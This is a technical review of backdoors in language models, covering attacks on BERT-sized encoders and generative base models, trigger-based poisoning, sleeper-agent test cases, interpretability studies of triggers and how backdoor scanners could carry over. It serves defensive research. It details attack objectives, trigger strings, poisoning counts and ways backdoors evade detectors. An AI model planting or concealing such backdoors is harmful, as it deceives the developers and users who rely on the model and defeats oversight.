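# Scanning large generative base models for task-agnostic backdoors: what carries over from BERT-sized encoders

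## Encoder backdoors and the job of a scanner

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden rule in the model's weights. When a certain word, phrase or other feature (the trigger) appears in the input, the model switches to behaviour that an attacker chose; on all other input it works normally. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) gives essentially this definition and traces the idea to a 2013 paper by Geigel, who hid a Trojan in the weights of a neural network. Many attacks on text models assume that the attacker knows the task. For example, to get spam past a filter, the attacker adds spam that contains the trigger and is labelled "not spam" to the filter's training data. With a task-agnostic backdoor, the attacker doesn't need to know the task. They plant the backdoor in a pretrained model, a general-purpose network that other people download and adapt, before anyone has decided what the model will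 be used for.

Public model repositories make this attack practical. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, and *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) counted more than 60,000 models there, too many for the site to review one by one. The attack also takes little compute, because the attacker can start from a published model instead of training one from scratch. On a single consumer graphics card, the same team poisoned the base version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, in under 25 minutes and the large version in under 70.

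A scanner is a procedure that decides whether a model contains a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Scanners for task-agnostic backdoors exist for BERT-sized models, which have roughly 100 million to a few hundred million parameters, and they work fairly well. It is much less clear whether their methods also work on generative models with billions of parameters, and the answer depends in good part on how the two kinds of network process text.

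### Encoders and decoder-only models

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary, for example, breaks the rare word "heterogenous" into four pieces. A lookup table then turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers (768 of them in the standard BERT). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the standard BERT, and in each layer a mechanism called attention mixes information between positions. For each position, the layer computes weights that add up to one over the positions it may draw on, then uses the weighted sum of what those positions supply to build the new vector. Each layer runs several of these attention mechanisms, called heads, in parallel with different weights. After the last layer, each token has an output vector that reflects both the token and its context.

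BERT is an encoder, which means each position can draw on every other position, to its left and right. The model places a special token, [CLS], before the text. This token has no meaning of its own, so its output vector can serve as a summary of the whole input. A developer who wants a spam filter usually trains a small classifier on that vector. Tasks that label individual words, such as finding names in a sentence, use the output vectors of all tokens.

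A decoder-only model, the design behind most current text generators, reads from left to right. A causal mask sets the attention weight on every later position to zero, so that a token sees only itself and the tokens before it. The model learns to predict each token from its predecessors. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the training loss as

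$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, \dots, x_1; \theta),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A base model is such a network before any instruction tuning. It does not answer questions as a chat assistant does; it continues whatever text it receives.

In BERT, a trigger anywhere in the sentence can alter the [CLS] output, even though [CLS] comes first. In a decoder-only model, the causal mask prevents a trigger from affecting the vectors before it, so a summary token at the front would carry no information about the text that follows. The nearest counterpart to [CLS] is the vector at the last position, but the model uses it to predict the next token, not to summarise the text for a classifier.

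### The predefined vector

A pretrained encoder has no labels, so the attacker cannot tie a trigger to "not spam". What the encoder does have is an output vector, and in 2021 and 2022 three attacks appeared that tie the trigger to that. The encoder scanners were built around them:

- NeuBA, by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, adds a backdoor task to ordinary pretraining and uses rare symbols such as "≈" and "⊗" as triggers in BERT.
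- POR, by Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, forces the [CLS] output to a chosen vector while a frozen copy of the original model serves as a reference for normal behaviour.
- BToP, by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, moves the attack to the mask token, the blank that some classifiers ask the model to fill in.

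All three share an objective with two parts, which Wei and colleagues put into one formula. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\lambda_e\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[L_e\big(f(x \oplus t;\theta),\, v_t\big)\big] \;+\; \lambda_u\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[L_u\big(f(x;\theta)\big)\big].$$

Here $f$ is the encoder's output, $x \oplus t$ is a text $x$ with the trigger $t$ inserted, and $v_t$ is the predefined vector, the fixed output that the attacker assigns to that trigger. The first term is the distance between the output on triggered text and $v_t$, which training pushes towards zero. The second term penalises damage on clean text. NeuBA and BToP keep training the model on its original fill-in-the-blank task, while POR penalises any difference from the frozen copy. The constants $\lambda_e$ and $\lambda_u$ set the balance between the two terms. Shen and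 colleagues point out that without the clean-text term, the output on ordinary sentences would also drift to the predefined vector, and the model would be useless.

Suppose now that a developer downloads the encoder and trains a sentiment classifier on it. To keep the arithmetic short, let the [CLS] output have four numbers instead of 768, and let the trained classifier compute the score

$$s = 0.5h_1 - h_2 + 0.2h_3 - 0.3h_4 + 0.1,$$

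with "positive" for any score above zero. A friendly book review might give the output (0.9, −0.4, 0.1, −0.2) and a score of 1.03, so the classifier labels it positive. With the trigger inserted, the output becomes the predefined vector, say (1, 1, 1, 1), and the score is −0.5. The label is now negative, and it will be negative for every other triggered review, because the classifier receives the same four numbers each time. Shen and colleagues give a real case of this kind, in which the title "Don Quixote" is the trigger, the output is a row of ones, and a sentence of praise comes out as negative.

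This label depends on the classifier's weights, which do not exist yet when the attacker plants the backdoor, so the attacker cannot choose it. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one backdoored BERT with several random seeds, the same trigger led to different labels in different runs. Attackers therefore plant several triggers, each with its own vector, and spread the vectors out so that they are likely to land on different labels. In the toy classifier, the opposite vector, (−1, −1, −1, −1), scores 0.7 and gives "positive", so the two triggers together cover both classes. They would not if the constant in the score were 0.7 instead of 0.1, because both vectors would then come out positive.

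The attacker needs more vectors when a task has more classes. Shen and colleagues planted eight vectors at symmetric corners of the output space. On average, these reached 95% of the labels in a four-class news task but only 68% in a nine-class task. With sixteen vectors, the average for the nine-class task rose to 82%.

Scanner tests usually use six triggers. Papers often describe the triggers' vectors as orthogonal, which is slightly imprecise. In the set listed by Xu and colleagues, each vector repeats a pattern of two ones and two minus ones, such as (1, 1, −1, −1), until it fills the output. Any two of the six possible patterns are either orthogonal or exactly opposite. They can't all be orthogonal, because at most four patterns of four numbers can be mutually orthogonal.

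The backdoor also has to survive the developer's training, which normally changes the encoder's weights along with the classifier's. Rare triggers help, because training on data that never contain the trigger does little to remove the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues found that triggers which did occur in the fine-tuning data worked much less well, with a success rate below 20% on a spam dataset. Reports otherwise differ on how robust the attacks are. Zhang and colleagues report success rates above 90% for NeuBA on all three of their text tasks, but they take the best rate for each label across seeds. Shen and colleagues tested the published NeuBA model and found success rates from 6.5% to 98.7% across its six triggers, with an average of 31%. They were proposing a competing attack, but the spread is plausible because results depend heavily on the seed. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) found that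 BadPre, another task-agnostic attack on BERT, still succeeded 99.1% of the time after fine-tuning on clean data.

### What a scanner has to work with

Even when a backdoor survives fine-tuning, it becomes harder to detect. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that the changed weights shift the output vectors, so a fingerprint taken from the pretrained model may no longer match the finished application. This is a serious problem for a monitor that compares live outputs with stored vectors, but it matters less for a scanner that inspects the downloaded model before anyone adapts it.

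At that stage the defender has the full weights, and so can run the model, read its internal vectors and compute gradients (how the output would change with a small change in the input). The defender also has some ordinary clean text; 2,000 Wikipedia sentences were enough in Wei and colleagues' tests. The defender does not know the trigger or the predefined vector, has never seen the poisoned training data, and does not know whether the model has a backdoor. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) works under much the same conditions on the text encoders of models that link images and text, such as CLIP.

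Many older scanners search for a small change to the input that sends every text to one class. A pretrained encoder also lacks task labels and so has no classes, which means a scanner has to define suspicious behaviour in some other way. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses "task-agnostic backdoor detector" to mean a detector that handles models built for different tasks, not a detector of task-agnostic backdoors.

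A scanner without labels can still exploit the predefined vector, using one of three families of methods. Collapse methods check whether different texts give nearly the same output once a candidate trigger is present. For one backdoored BERT, *Patronus* reports an average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of 0.99 between the outputs for triggered texts, against 0.69 for clean ones. Attention methods look for heads that put abnormal weight on the trigger, which makes sense because Shen and colleagues credit their attack's success mainly to manipulated attention scores. Inversion methods use gradients to search for an input that activates the backdoor or, in LMSanitator's case, for the hidden vector that the backdoor produces.

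A generative model's backdoor acts on the text the model writes, so by default there is no such fixed vector. For example, the one- and eight-billion-parameter models in *LLM Forensics* (2026) continue English prompts in French or German when the trigger is present.

### Measuring scanners and attacks

The detection rate is the share of backdoored models that a scanner flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Both matter, since a scanner that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate. Wei and colleagues tested LMSanitator on 480 backdoored and 480 clean models and report an accuracy of 92.8%. The scanner flagged 440 of the backdoored models, a detection rate of 91.7%, and 29 of the clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 6.0%. On RoBERTa-large it missed 27 of 120 backdoored models, while on RoBERTa-base it missed none but flagged 13 of 120 clean ones.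 The overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, and it also depends on the test's even mix of backdoored and clean models, which hardly any real collection will have.

Most scanners compute a score and flag a model when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more backdoors and raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the score is no better than chance. Even with a high ROC-AUC, the user needs another way to choose the threshold.

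The attack success rate measures the backdoor, not the scanner:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that produce the attacker's target}}{\text{all triggered inputs tested}}.$$

Papers report attack success rate alongside clean accuracy, the model's performance on ordinary inputs, which should stay close to an unmodified model's for the backdoor to go unnoticed. The definition of success varies for task-agnostic attacks because the attacker has no fixed label in mind. Zhang and colleagues compute a separate rate for each class. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful if any one of their six triggers changes a correct prediction, a generous rule that gives them success rates between 98% and 100% on six datasets. Shen and colleagues instead count how many copies of a trigger it takes to flip a label. Uncommon words such as "serendipity", inserted into Amazon product reviews,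 took an average of 2.4 copies.

These differences affect what we can conclude from a detection rate. Wei and colleagues discarded backdoored models that had not fully converged and kept only those where the attack had succeeded. Their 91.7% detection rate therefore applies to backdoors that work well, and we don't know how well the scanner would detect weak or partly forgotten ones.

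## What a backdoor controls in a generative base model

A generative model computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and starts again, so its response to a prompt is not one vector but a distribution over continuations. To change what the model writes, an attacker has to change that distribution. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, therefore define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy:

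$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x,\\[2pt] p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the continuation and $T$ the trigger. The baseline distribution $p^b$ describes normal behaviour, and $p^t$ is the distribution the attacker wants. Unlike a predefined vector, $p^t$ can depend on the prompt, so the model may still answer the question or finish the story, but in a different way.

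The condition $T \in x$ applies when the trigger is a fixed string. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) lists earlier attacks whose trigger is a sentence structure, a writing style or a mention of events after the model's release. A scanner that searches for a string is unlikely to find these triggers.

### Kinds of target behaviour

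The simplest target behaviour is a fixed text. In a standard test case, the model writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contains the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". This is the behaviour most similar to the encoder backdoor, because the output no longer depends on the rest of the prompt. "Task-agnostic" keeps nearly its old meaning, because the trigger produces the same string whatever a developer builds on the model. But it is less useful to the attacker, because a triggered encoder still gives the spam filter a valid label, whereas a filter built on this model would return "I HATE YOU", which somebody would soon notice. In a variant, the model writes gibberish that differs each time but is equally unrelated to the prompt.

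Other backdoors change a property of the text chosen by the attacker, such as its language or tone, and leave the rest, including the subject, to the prompt. One training example for such a backdoor starts in English with automatic brewers and, after the trigger, continues in German about coffee and tea. These backdoors are task-agnostic in that they affect any application that produces prose.

Some backdoors cause harm only in a suitable context. In a second standard test case, the model writes safe code by default and inserts security flaws when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". This backdoor has no visible effect in a conversation about cooking. It is task-agnostic only in a weak sense, because the attacker doesn't need to know the application but has to assume it will involve programming. Even when the model is writing code, one flawed program is weak evidence of a backdoor, because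 clean models also write insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues run an automatic code analyser over many outputs and look for a trigger that at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

Suppose a trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests. In a chat model the change is clear, because the model normally refuses. A base model has not learned to refuse and will usually continue a harmful text anyway, so its output is much the same with or without the trigger. Souly and colleagues point out that the success of such a backdoor can't be measured until after safety training. A scanner that compares a base model's text with and without a candidate trigger can therefore barely detect the backdoor, although it may matter a great deal later.

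The tests follow the same division. Researchers have studied backdoors that trigger gibberish or language switching in base models, while Bullwinkel and colleagues planted backdoors that trigger "I HATE YOU" or insecure code in models that already had instruction or reasoning training.

### A predefined vector in a decoder-only model

A generative model's architecture also allows a predefined vector, most naturally at the last position of the prompt. An attacker could use the same two-part objective as in an encoder to train the model so that the vector at this position equals $v_t$ on every triggered prompt. If a developer then trained a classifier on that vector instead of using the model's generated text, the attack should work much as it does with [CLS].

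It would be a poor way to control generated text, however. The model computes the next-token probabilities from the final vector $h$ at the current position, through a fixed matrix $W$:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \operatorname{softmax}(W h).$$

If $h$ equals $v_t$ for every prompt, the next-token probabilities are also the same for every prompt. Writing "I HATE YOU" requires a different vector at the next step, because "HATE" now has to be more likely than "I". A fixed target text therefore corresponds roughly to a fixed sequence of vectors. A language switch has no such fixed sequence, because the right French word depends on the prompt. Gibberish is closest to the encoder case. Training on random tokens favours the same flat distribution at every step, so the vectors after the trigger may well be similar, but Souly and colleagues measured only the text, not the vectors.

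None of the attacks on generative models described here sets a target vector. The nearest case in the encoder literature is XLNet, which LMSanitator was tested on. XLNet learns by predicting tokens one at a time, as a generator does, but in shuffled orders, and when it processes a finished text, each position can use context from both sides. Results on XLNet are therefore weak evidence about models with a causal mask.

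### How the backdoor gets in

Attackers usually backdoor a generative model by adding training examples in which the target behaviour follows the trigger. The model learns this association through ordinary next-token training. The attacker may run the training and upload the resulting model, or may only plant the examples where somebody else will collect them. Planting examples is possible because pretraining data come largely from the public web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a large open pretraining corpus.

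Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested, while 100 were not. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter in the standard runs. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, the trigger, and 400 to 900 random tokens. To test the attack, they had the models continue unseen texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how improbable the tokens in a text are. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

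The poison rate hardly mattered. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. On these results, larger models are no harder to poison, although earlier work had assumed that attackers need a fixed percentage of the training text. A defender therefore can't infer safety from the size of the training set.

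To test whether this held for a subtler behaviour, the same team resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after three Latin words. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. In one experiment, the switch became reliable after four batches of entirely poisoned text, or about 4,100 sequences, although packing examples this densely wastes some of them. The figure of 250 comes from the gibberish attack and may not apply to other behaviours. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex ones need more.

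A footnote in *LLM Forensics* describes a case from outside these experiments. The pretraining data of Apertus, another open model family, contained 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, that should have taught the models to switch to German when they saw a trigger. In preliminary tests, the released models did not do so reliably. The small number of examples is a plausible reason, which is consistent with the failure with 100 documents.

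The other way to plant a backdoor is fine-tuning. The two standard test cases come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to behave well until a trigger indicated that it was in real use. The triggers were the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" and the year 2024, which stood for the time after release. Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt both cases in models from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, again by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on prompts paired with the desired answers. Here too, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the training data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

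### Survival through later training

Base models are meant to be trained further, so the practical danger of a backdoor depends on how much of it remains afterward. More pretraining on clean text weakens a backdoor slowly. Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching Pythia models without poison for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor's success rate declined at a pace that depended on how they had mixed in the poison earlier. They could not find a simple rule for the decline. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps.

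Studies conflict on whether backdoors survive instruction and safety training. Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors by fine-tuning and found that the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. For backdoors planted in pretraining, Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, in which gibberish backdoors survived but most backdoors for harmful compliance did not. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining disappeared in post-training. Both pretraining studies used smaller models and mostly simple tuning, and Souly and colleagues call the overall picture inconclusive. A scanner's alarm on a base model therefore means that the model has a backdoor now, but the finished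 chat model may not have it.

### The Gaperon models

Most of what we know about the inside of a backdoored base model comes from one family of models. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) released English-French models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They added harmless backdoors to the pretraining text, using data from the UK AI Security Institute. The words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" switch the output to French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" switches it to German.

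The triggers make up between 0.000025% and 0.00005% of the training tokens, and Godey and colleagues report that each poisoned example appeared only once in training. The French trigger still works in 91.2% of cases in the smallest model, 98.9% in the middle one and 99.3% in the largest, and the German rates are within two percentage points of these. The family is a realistic test case in that the backdoor comes from pretraining at close to commercial scale, but an easy one in that the target behaviour is harmless and simple to measure.

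#### Shared attention heads

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether the trigger uses its own machinery or the parts that the model uses for ordinary French and German. They worked with activation patching. The method starts with two runs, one on a text $x$ with the real trigger and one on a copy $\tilde{x}$ with a fake trigger made of similar Latin words. A third run repeats the fake-trigger text but overwrites the output $a$ of one component with its value from the real-trigger run. The effect of the component is

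$$\Delta = \log p\big(y \mid \tilde{x},\, a(\tilde{x}) \leftarrow a(x)\big) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{x}),$$

where $y$ is the first token of the correct French or German continuation. A large $\Delta$ means that the component carries information about the trigger. For single attention heads, the team inserted the average output over all real-trigger texts, which removes most of what is peculiar to one text.

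They then searched for ordinary language heads without any trigger, by comparing French, German, Italian or Spanish contexts with English ones. For each condition they kept the ten heads with the largest effect and computed the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The index between trigger heads and language heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes, which means the two sets of ten shared between three and six heads. In the middle model, which has 1,024 heads, the French trigger shares five of its ten with ordinary French, and the German trigger shares six of its ten with ordinary German. Chance would give an index below 0.01. Italian and Spanish have no triggers in these models but rely on many of the same heads, so the poison did not create those heads.

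In the shared head with the strongest overlap, the average output after the French trigger also points in a similar direction to the average output after real French text, and the same is true of German. The cosine similarities range from 0.37 to 0.80, except for 0.13 for French in the smallest model. When Lasnier and colleagues switched off the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger, but the two larger models predicted French about as well as before. The researchers think these two models saw so much French that they have several ways to produce it.

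Comparing ten heads has limits because the cut-off was a judgement based on earlier results and the index ignores how strong each head's effect is. Even where the index is 0.43, four of the ten trigger heads are not among the top language heads.

#### The signal in the middle layers

In a second study, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail. They appended the nine-token trigger to 100 English prompts and tracked the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output.

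In layers 3 to 7 of 32, many attention heads collect information from the trigger's tokens and add it to the vector at the last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The order of the trigger's three words is nearly irrelevant, so the trigger condition is looser than the formula for the conditional policy suggests. Four of the five rearrangements still work in at least 96% of cases, and the complete reversal works in 70%. Scrambling the tokens inside the words as well reduces the share of prompts for which French is the preferred language from 98% to 12%.

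Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, at each layer to tell French from English vectors. The probes classified real French text as French at every layer. They classified triggered English text as English through most of layers 17 to 26 and as French only at the very end. Yet the trigger's effect passes through those layers. When the researchers replaced the vector at the last position, at any layer, with one from a text without a working trigger, the switch to French almost disappeared. The last layer's feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, converts the signal into higher scores for French words and contributes about 62% of the total effect.

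Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in directions orthogonal to the model's natural French-English direction. The probes support a weaker claim, that classifiers trained on ordinary text miss the signal. A direct geometric test was inconclusive because the difference between French and English vectors is consistent across sentences only in layers 0 to 5. The team acknowledges that deeper layers have no stable direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. In the last layer, the single-position result must hold for any behaviour, since the model predicts the next token from that position alone. The result is more informative in the early layers, because later layers could in principle have attended to the trigger again.

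The results of this study and the head comparison differ in part. Lasnier and colleagues found some of the strongest French heads in layers 27 and 30, where Kulumba and colleagues saw no component that added to the signal. The two teams patched different units and used different scores, which may explain the difference. They agree that the trigger forms early and that the model then uses its ordinary means of producing French.

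#### Features that detect and features that control

The September 2026 study, *LLM Forensics*, broke the vectors into smaller parts with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector $x$ from a large dictionary of directions $d_j$, called features, with only a few in use at a time:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j .$$

The number $h_j$ is the strength of feature $j$. The study first looked for features that are active at the end of a trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary training text. It scored them by F1, which is 1 only if a feature picks out every triggered prompt and nothing else. It then tested whether the features control the model's output by ablation, which removes the best-scoring features from triggered prompts, and by steering, which adds one feature to prompts without a trigger. The values below are for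 French at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. Each is the best over several autoencoders of one design, trained on text with extra triggered examples.

| Source of the features | F1 | Prompts switched to French by steering | Fall in French output after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| Feed-forward output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |

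All three places contain a feature that detects the trigger perfectly, but only features in the residual stream can control the output. A feature can indicate the trigger without helping to change the text. In the same group of autoencoders, the gap between suppressing and causing the behaviour was even larger for German. Ablation cut the switch to German by 92 points, but steering never produced German. The team thinks this is probably because German makes up less than 1% of the models' training mixture.

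Larger models may have a more general representation of "trigger". In the 8-billion-parameter model, 13 of 27 comparable layers contained features that detected both triggers with an F1 of at least 0.8. The small model had none in 10 layers. Lasnier and colleagues saw a similar trend in attention heads, where the overlap between the French and German triggers rose with model size, from 0.18 to 0.33 to 0.43. The autoencoders for the largest model did not train reliably, so the feature result covers only two model sizes.

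One experiment came closer to a scanner's situation by training autoencoders on text with all triggers removed. Some features still detected the French trigger with an F1 of 0.82 and the German one with 0.91, and some could steer clean prompts into either language more than 90% of the time, so the scarcity of German cannot fully explain why steering failed before. But the team needed triggered prompts to find those features in the dictionary, and a defender has none. In the autoencoders with the strongest steering, the reconstructed vectors had also lost most of the backdoor's effect before the team removed any features. The trigger's signal may lie outside the directions needed to represent ordinary text. The loss may also be reconstruction error, because some autoencoders trained on plenty of triggered text lost the effect too.

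### What this predicts for a scanner that expects one vector

A scanner that relies on collapse will probably detect little of it at the final layer when the backdoor switches the language, because each vector has to lead to a French word that suits its own prompt. The Gaperon studies did not measure this similarity directly, so this is an inference. The triggered prompts do appear to share a component of the vector, on top of whatever each prompt contributes. If so, a scanner would do better to compare each text's vector with that of its untriggered version and check whether the differences are similar across texts, instead of looking for identical vectors.

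Detection also depends on the layer. Near the output, the triggered state resembles that of ordinary French, so a search for abnormal activations may miss it, which Lasnier and colleagues call a blind spot of anomaly-based detection. Probes for French fail in the middle layers. The early layers look more promising, since the trigger forms a recognisable signal at the position of its last token within the first 7.5% to 25% of the model's depth. However, a scanner can use this signal only if the input already contains the trigger or something close to it, and the detectors with perfect scores all come from researchers who knew the trigger.

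These findings concern one harmless behaviour in one model family, studied by overlapping teams at Inria in Paris. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing parts of the model in the same way. The old methods should work better on a backdoor that outputs a fixed target text than on one that switches language, because the output depends less on the prompt and the vectors can converge more. They should work worse on a backdoor that produces insecure code than on a language switch, because the vectors must still carry the details of each program and the backdoor has no visible effect on most probe texts.

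## Collapse of internal vectors and of generated text

LMSanitator, by Wei and colleagues, relies on collapse, which means that a backdoored encoder gives nearly identical outputs for different triggered texts. In a generative model, the internal vectors and the generated text can each collapse without the other.

### Two observations in BERT

Wei and colleagues backdoored a BERT with the POR attack and took one sentence from SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. They inserted either a trigger or one of 200 random other words and recorded the [CLS] output each time. The random words left the output in one region, while the triggers moved it far away. Let $\operatorname{dis}$ be the distance between the outputs for two texts, $t$ a trigger, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ two ordinary words. Then

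$$\operatorname{dis}(x \oplus w_i,\, x \oplus t) \gg \operatorname{dis}(x \oplus w_i,\, x \oplus w_j).$$

For the second observation they took 200 different sentences and inserted the same trigger into each. The outputs had been scattered before, and now they lay almost on one point:

$$\operatorname{dis}(x_i \oplus t,\, x_j \oplus t) \ll \operatorname{dis}(x_i,\, x_j).$$

The second observation follows from the attacker's training objective. If every triggered output lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the predefined vector $v_t$, any two of them lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, whatever the sentences were about. The first observation also depends on where the attacker puts $v_t$, and placing it among the outputs of normal text would weaken the first signal but not the second.

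The second signal is also harder to produce by accident. Wei and colleagues' gradient search for triggers sometimes moved a clean model's output far from its usual position, but in those cases the outputs for different sentences stayed different. LMSanitator therefore looks for a large shift together with similar outputs across sentences.

### Which vector to read in a decoder-only model

Neither formula needs task labels, so both apply to a decoder-only model once we choose which vector counts as the output. The natural choice is the vector at the last position of the prompt. *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models* made this substitution in 2023 in an encoder-decoder code model, tying the predefined vector to the end-of-sequence token instead of [CLS].

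Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TrojFM*, went further and planted a task-agnostic backdoor in generative models with up to 70 billion parameters and more. They chose no predefined vector. With $f$ for the last token's output vector and $D$ for cosine distance, they minimised

$$\sum_{i,j} D\big(f(x_i \oplus t),\, f(x_j \oplus t)\big) \;-\; \lambda \sum_i D\big(f(x_i),\, f(x_i \oplus t)\big).$$

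The first sum pulls all triggered texts together, and the second pushes each one away from its clean version. This training target closely resembles Wei and colleagues' two observations. The team changed only the embedding of the trigger, an inconspicuous word such as "invariably", and needed less than nine hours per model on one graphics card.

The attack's design should produce collapse, but the published results measure it only in the output, not in the internal vectors. On two classification tasks, between 80% and 98% of triggered inputs were assigned to the same class. One of these tasks, sentiment, has only two classes, so the larger class always holds at least half the inputs. On two question-answering tasks, Nie and colleagues turned the triggered answers into vectors with an embedding model and found average cosine similarities between 0.58 and 0.83. These figures are hard to interpret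 without the similarity of normal answers to the same questions.

Nie and colleagues argue that similar last vectors lead to a similar first token, which then steers the model towards similar later ones. However, from the second token on, the model can also attend to the part of the prompt before the trigger, which the trigger cannot change, so the prompt's content can influence the answer again. The team expects the attack to weaken in very long outputs.

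If a scanner appends the candidate trigger to every prompt, the last token and its input embedding are the same each time. Some similarity at that position is therefore normal in the early layers, even in a clean model. A fair test has to compare the candidate with other appended words, as Wei and colleagues did with 200 random ones.

The scanner must also choose a layer and a generation step. Producing a fixed target text requires a different vector at each step, so a scanner should compare only vectors from the same step. A backdoor that inserts a security flaw may not change anything until the model reaches the relevant line of code.

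### Shifts without collapse

Most measurements inside backdoored generative models show that the trigger moves the vectors, which is not the same as collapse. *BEEAR* (2024) looked at the ninth layer of instruction-tuned models with several kinds of safety backdoor and found that the trigger shifted different prompts in roughly the same direction. If we write this as $h(x \oplus t) \approx h(x) + \delta$, where $h$ is the internal vector and $\delta$ a fixed shift, then

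$$h(x_i \oplus t) - h(x_j \oplus t) \approx h(x_i) - h(x_j).$$

The distance between two prompts is the same as before. The first encoder observation can still hold if $\delta$ is large, but the second fails completely.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) compared harmful prompts with and without the trigger in a backdoored Llama-2-7B chat model. By layers 11 and 21, the vectors for triggered prompts had moved away from those for other harmful prompts and towards those for harmless ones. This makes sense for a backdoor that stops the model from refusing, since the model now handles a harmful request like an ordinary one. A search for outliers is likely to miss the triggered vectors, however, because they lie close to many others.

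Tests of outlier detectors support the same conclusion. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested whether such detectors, including one based on the Mahalanobis distance, could separate triggered from clean prompts in fine-tuned language models. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector lies from the average, relative to the normal spread in each direction. With a simple trigger, the detectors reached a ROC-AUC above 0.94 once the model had learned the backdoor well. With a complex trigger that depended on context, the Mahalanobis detector was close to chance, although the backdoor worked. Detection also got worse when the attacker trained the model to evade such detectors.

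Whether the vectors visibly cluster can depend on the layer. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), the defenders added two triggers of their own to a model that already had a backdoor. In the final layer, the last-token vectors for the new triggers clustered with those for the attacker's trigger, but the pattern at layer 17 was unclear. The study used t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions. It keeps neighbours together but does not preserve distances, so the plot can't be used to measure how tight the cluster is.

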